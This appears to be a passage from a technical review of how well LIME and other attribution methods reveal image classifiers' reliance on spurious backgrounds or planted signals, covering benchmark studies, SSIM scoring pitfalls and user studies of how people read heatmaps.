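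LIME then explains the log-odds of "wolf" against "husky" for every picture, whichever class the classifier predicted. With grey fill, the background's average weight in each group should have the sign shown in the table.

| How the classifier behaves | Wolf on snow | Wolf on grass | Husky on snow | Husky on grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes snow as evidence for "wolf" | + | 0 | + | 0 |
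| Takes grass as evidence for "husky" | 0 | − | 0 | − |
| Takes brightness as evidence for "wolf" | + | − | + | − |
| Ignores real backgrounds but loses confidence when they are painted over | + | + | − | − |

In the last row, the sign depends on the animal rather than the ground, because the paint moves the log-odds towards zero whether they started positive or negative. Testing only wolves on snow would give the same result in every row but the second. Van Busschbach's three photographs covered every group except wolves without snow. The zeros for huskies without snow fit the first row, but they would also fit the third, because brightness can have an effect that doesn't show in the labels.

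Real classifiers will often mix these patterns, so the tester should also compare the classifier's outputs for each animal on the two backgrounds. This tests reliance on the background directly, using pictures that already exist. Suppose that moving the animal from snow to grass changes the prediction for 60% of the huskies and 10% of the wolves. The average of 35% applies to the balanced sample. If, in ordinary use, 2% of the pictures are huskies on snow and 48% are wolves on snow, the prediction depends on the snow in 0.02 × 60% + 0.48 × 10%, or 6%, of all pictures.

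## Tests on classifiers whose reliance is known

Pairing animals with different backgrounds tests a particular classifier. To test the explanation method, researchers plant a signal in the training pictures, confirm that the classifier has learned it, and check whether the explanation shows it. Without this check, people tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible, which *AttributionLab* (2023) describes as confirmation bias.

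Most of these studies compare several attribution methods, which assign each pixel or patch an importance, called its attribution. LIME is one of these methods, and its attributions are the surrogate's weights. Many of the others use gradients, which measure how much the score responds to tiny changes in each pixel.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto a sky background and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell the animals apart. The network was 97% accurate both on these pictures and on the backgrounds alone.

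The study applied 15 attribution methods to 190 pictures. For LIME, it used 50 patches and 1,000 masked pictures. It compared each explanation with two masks. The ideal mask is 1 everywhere on the background and 0 on the animal. The weighted mask is an explanation of the background without an animal, multiplied by the ideal mask so that it is 0 where the animal would stand.

LIME's average similarity was 0.59 to the ideal mask and 0.88 to the weighted mask. Across all 15 methods, the scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.70 for the ideal mask and from 0.78 to 0.98 for the weighted one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify a spurious background.

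### What a similarity of 0.59 means

The scores come from the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures in small windows and averages the results. For a window with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and covariance c, it is

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + 0.0001) / (m₁² + m₂² + 0.0001) × (2c + 0.0009) / (s₁² + s₂² + 0.0009).

The small constants are the usual ones for values between 0 and 1. The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares patterns. Identical windows score 1.

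Suppose an explanation has the value 0.6 throughout a background window where the ideal mask is 1. Both are uniform, so the second fraction is 1 and the score is 1.2/1.36, or 0.88. On the animal, where the mask is 0, an explanation with a value of 0.1 scores only 0.01. The index therefore penalizes weak marking of the background only slightly, but heavily penalizes any attribution on the animal.

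This makes 0.59 hard to interpret. If the background covers 80% of the picture, a useless map with the value 1 everywhere scores almost 0.80, because it matches the mask on the whole background. Adebayo and colleagues use random noise as a baseline, which scores about 0.000003. But noise differs from pixel to pixel, which makes the second fraction very small, whereas LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same value. A fairer baseline would give each patch a random value between 0 and 1. By a rough calculation, such maps score about 0.56 inside the patches and about 0.4 once windows that cross patch borders are included. LIME scored higher than that, but by a much smaller margin than over noise.

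Another experiment in the same paper shows how similar two unrelated explanations can be. It used LIME to explain how a network trained on clothes and the network trained on birds and dogs classified pictures of clothes. The two networks' explanations had an SSIM of 0.72, although their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.18.

The weighted mask has a different weakness, because it comes from the explanation method under test. A score of 0.88 means that LIME marks the background in much the same way whether or not an animal is there. This could happen because the classifier ignored the animal, or because LIME always gave high weights to the same bright patches of sky, whatever the classifier did. VarGrad, a gradient method, scored 0.98 against the weighted mask and 0.075 against the ideal one. Its maps were probably almost blank, which would make them very similar to each other.

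As in the husky experiment, a sound comparison classifier would have helped separate these possibilities. The paper includes an ordinarily trained bird-and-dog network that is 94% accurate, but gives no mask scores for it.

### Whether the classifier ignored the animal

The ideal mask also assumes that the animal has no effect. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) dispute this. They trained a model on the same data and found that it could be highly accurate on animals alone, on backgrounds alone and on both together. Its accuracy on backgrounds therefore doesn't show that a correct explanation should ignore the animal.

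Swapping backgrounds can show how much they affect a classifier's predictions. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images of aeroplanes in front of a coast and cats in a bedroom, then tested it on other combinations of object and background.

| Test pictures | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Same pairings as in training | 96.65% correct |
| Backgrounds alone | 90.10% match the usual class |
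| Objects alone | 58.45% correct |
| Cats on the coast, aeroplanes in the bedroom | 64.55% match the background |

(The paper calls the last figure accuracy. The order in which it lists the labels indicates that a prediction counts as correct when it matches the background.)

When object and background conflicted, the network followed the object in about 35% of the pictures, although it seems to rely almost entirely on background if we look only at the second and third rows. He and colleagues still use a mask of the background as the correct explanation. Against this mask, one gradient method scored 0.81 and another, Integrated Gradients, scored 0.25. In one example they show, Integrated Gradients marked both the aeroplane and the sky. Marking both may well be the more faithful explanation for a network that follows the object in a third of conflicts. They report no mask score for LIME.

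### Making the signal indispensable

Zhou and colleagues, whose co-authors include Ribeiro, avoid this problem by making the object useless. They take photographs of two similar bird species and keep each label with probability r, otherwise replacing it with the other species. They then add a signal, such as a watermark, to every picture in one of the new classes. A classifier that uses only the birds can expect an accuracy of at most

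max(r, 1 − r).

At r = 0.5, the labels are random with respect to the birds, so a classifier can reliably exceed 50% accuracy only by using the signal. It could beat 50% by luck on a small test set, but the chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 pictures correctly is less than 10⁻⁴³. At r = 0.8, a classifier can reach 80% accuracy from the birds alone, so one that scores 95% must use the signal. Researchers can therefore partly control how much a classifier needs the signal by changing r.

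The correct explanation must also include places where the signal could have been. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the classifier may use only the top of the image, where a missing watermark indicates the second class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both places as part of the signal region.

They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, using watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue as signals. About 70 reached more than 95% accuracy. For these they computed the attribution share, calculated like the background share but for the signal region. The share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods, including LIME, consistently came close. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, with an average share of 69% where the region covered 40% of the picture. A map that spread its attribution evenly would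 have got 40%.

Sampling noise alone could cause a shortfall of this size for LIME. Suppose 24 of 60 patches lie in the signal region and share a total weight of 1, while the other 36 have no effect. With 1,000 masked pictures and the noise level used earlier, each irrelevant patch gets an average absolute weight of about 0.01, for a total of 0.36. The signal region's share of the attribution is then 1/1.36, or 74%, even though the weights are right on average. More masks would bring the share closer to 100%.

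### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Planting a signal shows whether an explanation can find it. An auditor also needs to know what explanations look like when the signal isn't in the picture, and when the classifier doesn't use it. Adebayo and colleagues measured all three in their 2022 paper, using the classifiers they had certified as "spurious" or "normal" with the spurious score. The measures are again SSIM scores:

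- The known-signal measure compares a reliant classifier's explanation of a picture that contains the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. High is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares explanations from a reliant and a normal classifier on pictures without the signal. If they are very similar, someone who has only such pictures is unlikely to notice the fault.
- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on pictures with the signal. High is bad, because the normal classifier should ignore the signal. A second version compares the normal classifier's explanation with the ideal map for the reliant one.

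The tests covered four gradient methods but not LIME. The table gives results for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network.

| Measure | Hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients | Hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation | Dog photographs, Integrated Gradients | Dog photographs, Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
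| Tag: known signal | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Tag: false alarm against the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Background blur: known signal | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Background blur: cause for concern | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Background blur: false alarm | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

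Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can show reliance on a visible tag when the user knows to look for it, but often suggest the same reliance in a normal classifier, which ignores the tag. Results for the stripes were similar. For dog photographs, the methods hardly distinguished the two kinds of classifier. With the plain gradient, the normal classifier's maps were slightly more similar to the ideal tag map (0.76) than the reliant classifier's were (0.71).

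SSIM exaggerates both the successes and the false alarms here. The ideal map is black except for a small tag. If the tag covers 2% of the picture, a blank explanation could score above 0.9 because it matches the ideal map almost everywhere. So neither a normal classifier's score of 0.77 nor a reliant classifier's 0.79 proves that the explanation marked the tag. The share of attribution on the tag would have shown this more clearly. The scores do show that similarity to the ideal map was a poor way to tell the two classifiers apart.

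The blur has a much larger ideal map than the tag because it covers the whole background. Gradient maps are often mostly dark, so they may score poorly against a large bright area whatever the classifier does. This could explain part of the gap between tag and blur, but probably not all of it, because the same four methods scored 0.58 to 0.70 against the ideal background mask in 2020. The blur results also need checking because a separate table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on hand X-rays, with no explanation for the difference.

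The cause-for-concern scores are easy to misread as well. A similarity of 0.35 is weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the reliant and normal classifiers produced different explanations of pictures without the tag. But that difference is useful only to someone who has both classifiers and knows how much explanations from two normal classifiers differ. An auditor usually has only one classifier, and so sees a slightly unusual map of a hand without another map to compare it with.

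### Which findings should apply to LIME

The finding about absent signals should apply to LIME at least as strongly. LIME can't give any weight to a hospital tag that isn't in the image, just as it couldn't give any to the missing snow in the husky picture. It might weight the remaining patches slightly differently for a classifier that relies on the tag, but those weights wouldn't show that the classifier relies on a tag.

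Whether an explanation can reveal a small signal also depends on how the image is divided into segments. Adebayo and colleagues tested an explanation method that, like LIME, begins with this step. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. LIME would probably have the same trouble, as it did with the codes in scanned documents when it used ordinary superpixels.

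LIME's result is harder to predict when the classifier relies on blur. If the classifier recognises a class by its blurred background, painting that background grey may lower the score, and LIME may correctly highlight the background. The viewer would still have to guess that blur was the reason. Filling a blurred patch with its mean colour changes it very little, so LIME could miss the reliance if it uses that fill.

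The false alarms are the finding least likely to carry over unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2020 that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change when the upper layers of a network are replaced with random values. Such a method can mark the sharp edges of a tag for almost any classifier. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so if hiding the tag doesn't change them, the tag's weight is zero apart from sampling noise. LIME's false alarms come from the fill that replaces hidden parts of the image, which affects large backgrounds more than small tags. A low false-alarm rate for LIME on tags would therefore be poor evidence about its false-alarm rate on snow backgrounds.

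### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than the 2022 results suggest. They replace the human viewer with a detector network that predicts from an explanation whether the explained classifier relies on the planted signal. The score is the detector's accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

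The signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each signal, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean classifiers. They then trained the detector on explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on the other 60, using new pictures. The pictures came from dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which shows solid objects in a coloured room.

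The original idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of reliant and clean classifiers, a perfect detector's average loss, in bits, would be

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two collections of explanations. D is 0 if the collections have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because their detectors were rarely good enough for this formula to hold.

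| Signal | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, other classes without the signal | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, other classes without the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These results are for Integrated Gradients, and the paper doesn't test LIME. On 3dshapes, the detector could almost perfectly identify a classifier that relied on the signal, using pictures without the signal from classes that had never had it. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these maps that a person could use.

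The detector had been given explanations from 70 classifiers with exactly the same fault, so the signal was unknown only in the sense that nobody pointed it out. A hospital auditing one suspicious network has no such collection. The maps could also differ because training on altered pictures changed the classifiers in some general way, even if the maps never marked the square or stripe. High accuracy shows that the explanations depend on the classifier, which is necessary for faithfulness, but it doesn't show that they mark the right place.

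Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the SSIM measures, because heatmaps of pure noise still scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure. This conflicts with the 2022 paper, which puts the similarity of two random pictures below 0.00023. The difference may come from the scale of the pixel values. If software expects values from 0 to 255 but receives values from 0 to 1, the formula's constants are so large relative to those values that almost any two maps score as similar. With that mismatch, uniform noise scores about 0.96 against a mostly black map and 0.997 against other noise, close to the 0.965 and 0.996 that Cardozo and colleagues report. The problem they found may therefore lie partly in the settings used for SSIM, and a published score is hard to use without knowing those settings.

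### Strengthening the signal step by step

A classifier can also rely only partly on a signal, and a faithful explanation should then give that signal partial weight. He and colleagues test this with a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes the classifier predict a chosen class. They add a white square to the lower right corner of 5% of the training pictures and save copies of the network as it learns the pattern. For each copy, they record the probability of the chosen class and the fraction of the square that falls within the explanation's top 10% of pixels. The score is the correlation between these two values across the copies.

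Two related tests use other trends. One reveals the square gradually, from 10% to 100%. The other uses no square and checks whether explanations change less as training settles down. None of the three tests judges an explanation by deleting the pixels it ranks highest. He and colleagues had found that on complex pictures, deleting random pixels often lowered the score more than deleting the top-ranked ones.

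LIME's results varied. In one example from the training test, its correlation was 0.607, against 0.979 for a plain gradient map. On Tiny ImageNet, which has photographs in 200 classes, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP did worst of the ten methods. But when He and colleagues gradually revealed other arrangements of squares in CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, LIME was among the best.

He et al. attribute the poor results to larger sampling and fitting errors on complex data. Patch size probably matters too. On CIFAR-10, LIME improved with more patches up to about 70, then gained little. At 70 patches, each patch in a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image has about 15 pixels, and the white square has 16. In a 224 by 224 pixel Tiny ImageNet image, the 64-pixel square would fill only about 9% of one patch. The advice to use 70 patches therefore shouldn't be applied to snow, which is much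 larger than a patch.

The correlation doesn't measure how much of the signal an explanation covers. Suppose the probability of the chosen class rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. An explanation that covers 1%, 2% and 3% of the square has a correlation of 1. One that covers 60%, 95% and 92% has a correlation of 0.82, although it covers nearly all of the square once the classifier relies on it. These scores show whether an explanation follows changes in reliance, but they can't be converted into a rate of missed signals.

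Yang and Kim (2019) varied how much classifiers relied on pasted dogs by changing the training data in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They trained ten classifiers to recognise ten kinds of scene. For the first, they pasted dogs into every bamboo forest and no other kind of scene. For each later classifier, they added dogs to one more kind of scene, until dogs appeared in all ten and gave no information about the scene. They then removed the dogs from bamboo forests and measured how far accuracy fell.

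Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points when dogs appeared in one to six kinds of scene. With seven or more, it changed by no more than 2 points in either direction. The ten classifiers therefore provide roughly two levels of reliance, and a benchmark that required ten evenly spaced explanations would be testing for differences that the direct test didn't find.

### Including a classifier that ignores the background

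The same benchmark contains a comparison well suited to LIME, although Yang and Kim didn't test it. They made 100,000 pictures by pasting ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene in every combination, then trained one classifier to label the object and another to label the scene.

| | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete picture | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Background replaced with grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
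| Object removed | 9.7% | 95.5% |

An explanation method can be applied to both classifiers on the same pictures, and it should give the background almost all the weight for the scene classifier and almost none for the object classifier. Yang and Kim's model contrast score is the difference between two such classifiers in a region's average attribution, so a method can't score well by marking the same eye-catching region for both.

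They also define two false-alarm tests that need only one classifier. The first uses the scene classifier, for which a pasted object is less useful than the scenery it covers, and counts how often the explanation gives the object at least as much attribution as that scenery had. The second adds a dog-like pattern, adjusted so that it hardly changes the classifier's outputs, and checks whether it changes the explanation. Yang and Kim find that some methods produce more false alarms than others, and that the ranking depends on the test.

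Someone who wants to use LIME on their own classifier can repeat the main comparison by training one version with backgrounds that predict the class and another with random backgrounds. They would swap backgrounds between images to confirm that the two versions differ in reliance, then run LIME on both with the same patches, masks and fill. The signed background weights from the two versions can be used to set a threshold for calling a classifier reliant and to estimate how many false positives and false negatives that threshold produces. Training each version several times would show how much the result depends on the particular network.

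Even if LIME flags most classifiers that rely on background, a high false-alarm rate can make most of its flags wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 classifiers rely on background and LIME flags 90% of those 20, or 18. If it also flags 30% of the other 80, 24 of its 42 flags are false. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, only 4 of its 22 flags would be false. Of these studies, only the 2020 experiment reports LIME's results on a planted background scene, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

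| Study | Planted signal | LIME tested? | Missed reliance | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Sky or bamboo behind the animal | Yes | LIME's similarity to the ideal mask was 0.59, with no rate of misses | No scores for a sound classifier |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Tag, stripes, background blur | No | Similarity to the ideal map was 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.35 for blur | Normal classifiers' maps had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the ideal tag map |
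| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | Watermark, blur, noise, brightness, hue | Yes | No method consistently put nearly all attribution on the signal | 31% of SHAP's attribution fell outside the signal region, on average |
| He and colleagues, 2023 | White squares | Yes | LIME followed the signal poorly on Tiny ImageNet and well in one CIFAR-10 test | No separate rate |
| Cardozo and colleagues, 2022 | Square, stripe, noise | No | Detector accuracy was 72 to 100%, with both kinds of error combined | Included in the same figure |
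| Yang and Kim, 2019 | Objects pasted into scenes | No | Not the aim of the tests | More common with some methods, with rankings that depend on the test |

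## What people conclude from the explanations

People can misunderstand a classifier even when an explanation marks the background correctly. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2020 and 2022 by showing people explanations and asking whether they would recommend the classifier. They didn't show LIME explanations in either study, so the results are evidence about how people read highlighted pictures in general.

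### Rating a classifier for sale

For the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with a classifier's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

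The background-reliant classifier was trained on pictures of ten dog breeds, each with its own background, such as beagles in a canyon, pugs on a highway and Great Pyrenees on snow. The heatmaps came from three gradient methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture.

| Heatmap | Sound classifier, median | Background-reliant classifier, median | Sound classifier, mean | Background-reliant classifier, mean |
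| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two methods, most people preferred the sound classifier, though some still recommended the faulty one. With Integrated Gradients, the faulty classifier got a slightly higher average rating than the sound one. Participants also rated the sound classifier about a point lower with Integrated Gradients maps than with the other maps. An unconvincing map can therefore lead viewers to wrongly doubt a good classifier.

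When participants explained their ratings of the background-reliant classifier, most said that the map didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected. For the other faulty classifiers, such as one trained on random labels, they mainly cited wrong predictions, and they rejected those classifiers more firmly. The background-reliant classifier probably made few visible mistakes, because each class appeared against the same kind of background in the test pictures as in the training pictures.

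The study doesn't describe a group that saw predictions without heatmaps. Seeing four beagles in the same canyon might make a tester suspicious even without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the heatmaps contributed.

### With and without a warning

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added such a group. About half of the study's 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5.

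Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested two kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much they affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
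| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that unwarned participants didn't conclusively reject the faulty classifier with any of the methods, and that warned participants rejected it only with TCAV. This is right if rejection means a median rating below 3. But without a warning, all three methods still lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 (recommending it) to 3 (undecided).

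The result for TCAV also looks less impressive beside the sound classifier's ratings. The warning lowered the median rating of both classifiers by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. Some of TCAV's apparent success may just reflect greater suspicion. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a real improvement.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

A tester might notice that a classifier relies on snow and still recommend it to a customer who works only in snow, so recommendations are an indirect measure of understanding. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured understanding more directly in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by asking people to predict a classifier's output on new pictures.

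One of the study's three tasks used pictures of wolves and huskies and an Inception network trained to classify them by background. The 242 participants, recruited online, each completed three sessions. In each session, they studied five pictures with the network's predictions and, in most groups, a heatmap, then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps.

The network was wrong on half of the pictures, so someone who always named the animal shown would score 50%. One comparison group saw no explanations. Another saw maps of eye-catching areas, made without using the network, to control for the possibility that any extra picture makes people pay more attention.

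Colin and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness after K training pictures as

utility = accuracy of people who saw explanations / accuracy of people who saw none.

They then combine the values from the three sessions into one overall score.

| Explanation during training | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Overall utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
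| Eye-catching areas | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Plain gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

The improvement was statistically significant for Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad. The study didn't include LIME. Of the three methods, Occlusion is the most similar to LIME. It covers one square of the image at a time and records the change in score. Both methods produce coarse maps, which Colin and colleagues suggest suit a broad feature such as background. LIME might therefore do about as well, but it hides many patches at once and usually shows outlines rather than a heatmap.

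These accuracies give a rough estimate of how many participants knew that the network follows the background. The estimate assumes that the network always does so, and that participants who knew this scored 100% while the rest named the animal and scored 50%. By this estimate, about 26% of participants without explanations knew the rule in the last session, compared with 56% of those shown Occlusion maps and 68% of those shown Grad-CAM maps, the best of the maps.

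The other two tasks show that this success depends on the problem. Heatmaps helped people predict how a network sorted leaves into two plant families, although different methods worked best there. They gave no significant help with a network that confused kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because heatmaps show *where* to look but not *what* matters there. Highlighting the ears on both foxes is little help if the network is responding to a small difference in ear shape.

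They also compared utility with the deletion scores that many papers use to judge faithfulness. Explanations with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and possibly less so. A good deletion score is therefore no reason to expect readers to understand an explanation.

### Recent studies with LIME

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed LIME explanations of images to 60 people with no background in explanation research. Participants saw five pictures on which three networks made the same predictions, and had to choose the most accurate network from the explanations alone. The networks' accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%.

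In the control group, people who saw LIME explanations chose correctly 36% of the time, hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing. They rated the explanations' usefulness at 5.4 out of 7, but after another 15 minutes with them, they chose correctly 32% of the time. Participants were split across four explanation methods and three groups, so each figure comes from only about five people, and the accuracies are very uncertain. The contrast still shows why researchers need to test people, rather than only ask them whether an explanation helped.

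The task also relies on the better network having a more sensible-looking explanation. Zhang and colleagues picked pictures for which this was true because they wanted to test the participants rather than the explanations. Someone who learned from the task to judge networks this way could be misled by an explanation that highlights the wolf but misses the network's reliance on snow.

Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, divided 280 people into seven groups, including one that saw LIME explanations and one that saw none. Participants predicted which emotion a network would assign to each of 28 faces, half of which it misclassified. They understood the network better when the explanation described facial movements in words, such as a wrinkled nose or a raised eyebrow, which fits the distinction between where and what. However, participants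 could see the explanations while predicting, so an explanation could have given away the answer without teaching them how the network works. The study also did not examine background.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports a study with 43 participants that did not test LIME. Participants looked at a heatmap and a masked picture and named the object. They then saw the original picture and its label, and chose the clearest and most accurate explanation. Like a localization score, this task favours explanations that highlight the object, whether or not the classifier relies on it.

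### Why the 2016 students did better

In the original 2016 experiment, the share of students who named snow or background rose from 44% to 93%. Much of the apparent advantage over the 2020 and 2022 results comes from what the researchers counted. A student only had to mention background as something the classifier *might* use. The closest equivalent in 2020 is the reason participants gave, and most of them said that the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, though not all of those who said this rejected the classifier.

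The choice of pictures also helped the 2016 students, because it included two mistakes that suggested the classifier relied on snow. Colin and colleagues also showed participants many mistakes. In the 2020 study, the breed and the scenery always matched, so even participants who saw a canyon highlighted had no example of it causing a mistake.

Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations work when people already know which signal to look for. In the 2016 experiment, mostly the experimenters knew, because they had built the snow signal into the training data and chosen pictures that revealed the classifier's reliance on it. An auditor with an unfamiliar classifier has to find such pictures first.

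Snow is also easier to see and name than some of the signals planted in the 2022 paper, such as background blur.

Expertise probably also helped. The 2016 students may have learned in their machine-learning courses that classifiers can pick up accidental patterns, while about a quarter of the 2022 participants were unfamiliar with machine learning. But most participants in 2020 had experience and still gave mixed ratings, so expertise can't be the whole explanation.

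The lack of a control group in the 2016 study matters less because Colin and colleagues measured how much people improve without explanations. Those people gained about seven points between the first and last sessions, while people who had seen Grad-CAM maps finished 21 points ahead of them. If LIME helps about as much as the better heatmaps, the explanations probably caused a good part of the improvement in the 2016 study.

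### Two errors of reading

The first error is to assume that the classifier relies on whatever a person would name in the highlighted region, such as snow, when it may be responding to brightness. The wolf and husky test used by Colin and colleagues probably couldn't detect this error. If snow was the brightest ground in the test pictures, people who thought the rule was "snow" would give the same answers as people who thought it was "bright ground".

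The second error is to take a highlighted animal as proof that the background doesn't matter. Several studies encourage this reading by treating an expected highlight as a good sign. But LIME can miss the classifier's reliance on the background because the fill resembles that background, one visible piece of snow is enough for the classifier, the display shows only five patches, or ordinary superpixels obscure a small signal, as Telnoff and colleagues found.

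An explanation that highlights only the animal can lower the probability that a classifier relies on background without ruling it out. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 classifiers rely on background, and LIME highlights only the animal for 20 of these and for 45 of the other 50. Of the 65 classifiers with such explanations, 20 rely on background, so the explanation lowers the probability from 50% to 31%.

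### Wording a conclusion

Writers can prevent both errors by describing what the tester changed and what happened to the score. They should use the phrase "relies on the background" only for results from direct tests. The findings in this table are invented.

| Finding | Wording it supports | Wording that claims too much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With grey fill, the snow in one photograph has a weight of 0.55 | "In LIME's altered versions of this photograph, the 'wolf' score was on average 0.55 higher with the snow visible than with grey in its place." | "The classifier recognises wolves by snow." |
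| LIME outlines five patches, all on the animal | "The five patches with the largest positive weights were on the animal. We did not test other backgrounds." | "The classifier ignores the background." |
| Moving 50 animals from snow to grass changes 18 predictions, while moving them to different snow changes one | "In our sample, the classifier relied on something about the snow. Replacing it with grass changed 36% of predictions." | "Snow decides 36% of the classifier's predictions in use." |
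| Darkening the snow has the same effect as grass, and pale sand has the same effect as snow | "The classifier responds to bright ground, including sand." | "The classifier has learned what winter looks like." |

The first wording is clumsier than "LIME shows that the snow matters", but it mentions the grey paint, which may have caused the drop. "The classifier focuses on the snow" has the same problem as the wording in the last column, because it suggests that the classifier picks out snow as an object, as a person would.

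According to Adebayo and colleagues, anyone testing a suspected signal must also use pictures that contain it and explain the class that it accompanies. If none of the 30 X-rays in a test has a hospital tag, finding no highlighted tags does not show whether the classifier relies on them. Testers should therefore report how many pictures contained the suspected signal and which class score they explained.

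With these details and the main settings, an invented conclusion for the wolf and husky classifier could read:

> We explained the log-odds of "wolf" against "husky" for 50 animals, each pasted onto snow and onto grass. We chose the animals before seeing any predictions. We ran LIME ten times per picture with 2,000 masks, treating the background as one region. The snow's average weight was 1.8 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1) with grey fill and 0.3 with the region's mean colour as fill. Replacing snow with grass changed 18 of 50 predictions, and replacing it with different snow changed one. The classifier therefore relies on something about the snow in these pictures. We have not tested whether this is its brightness, colour or texture, or how the classifier behaves on other backgrounds.

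The authors can test this wording much as Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps, by giving the paragraph to a few coworkers, showing them new pictures, including a husky on a pale beach, and asking what the classifier will predict. The paragraph doesn't say whether brightness or texture matters, so the right answer for the beach is "I can't tell". If most of the coworkers confidently answer "husky", they have read "something about the snow" as "snow", and the authors should make the untested alternatives more prominent.
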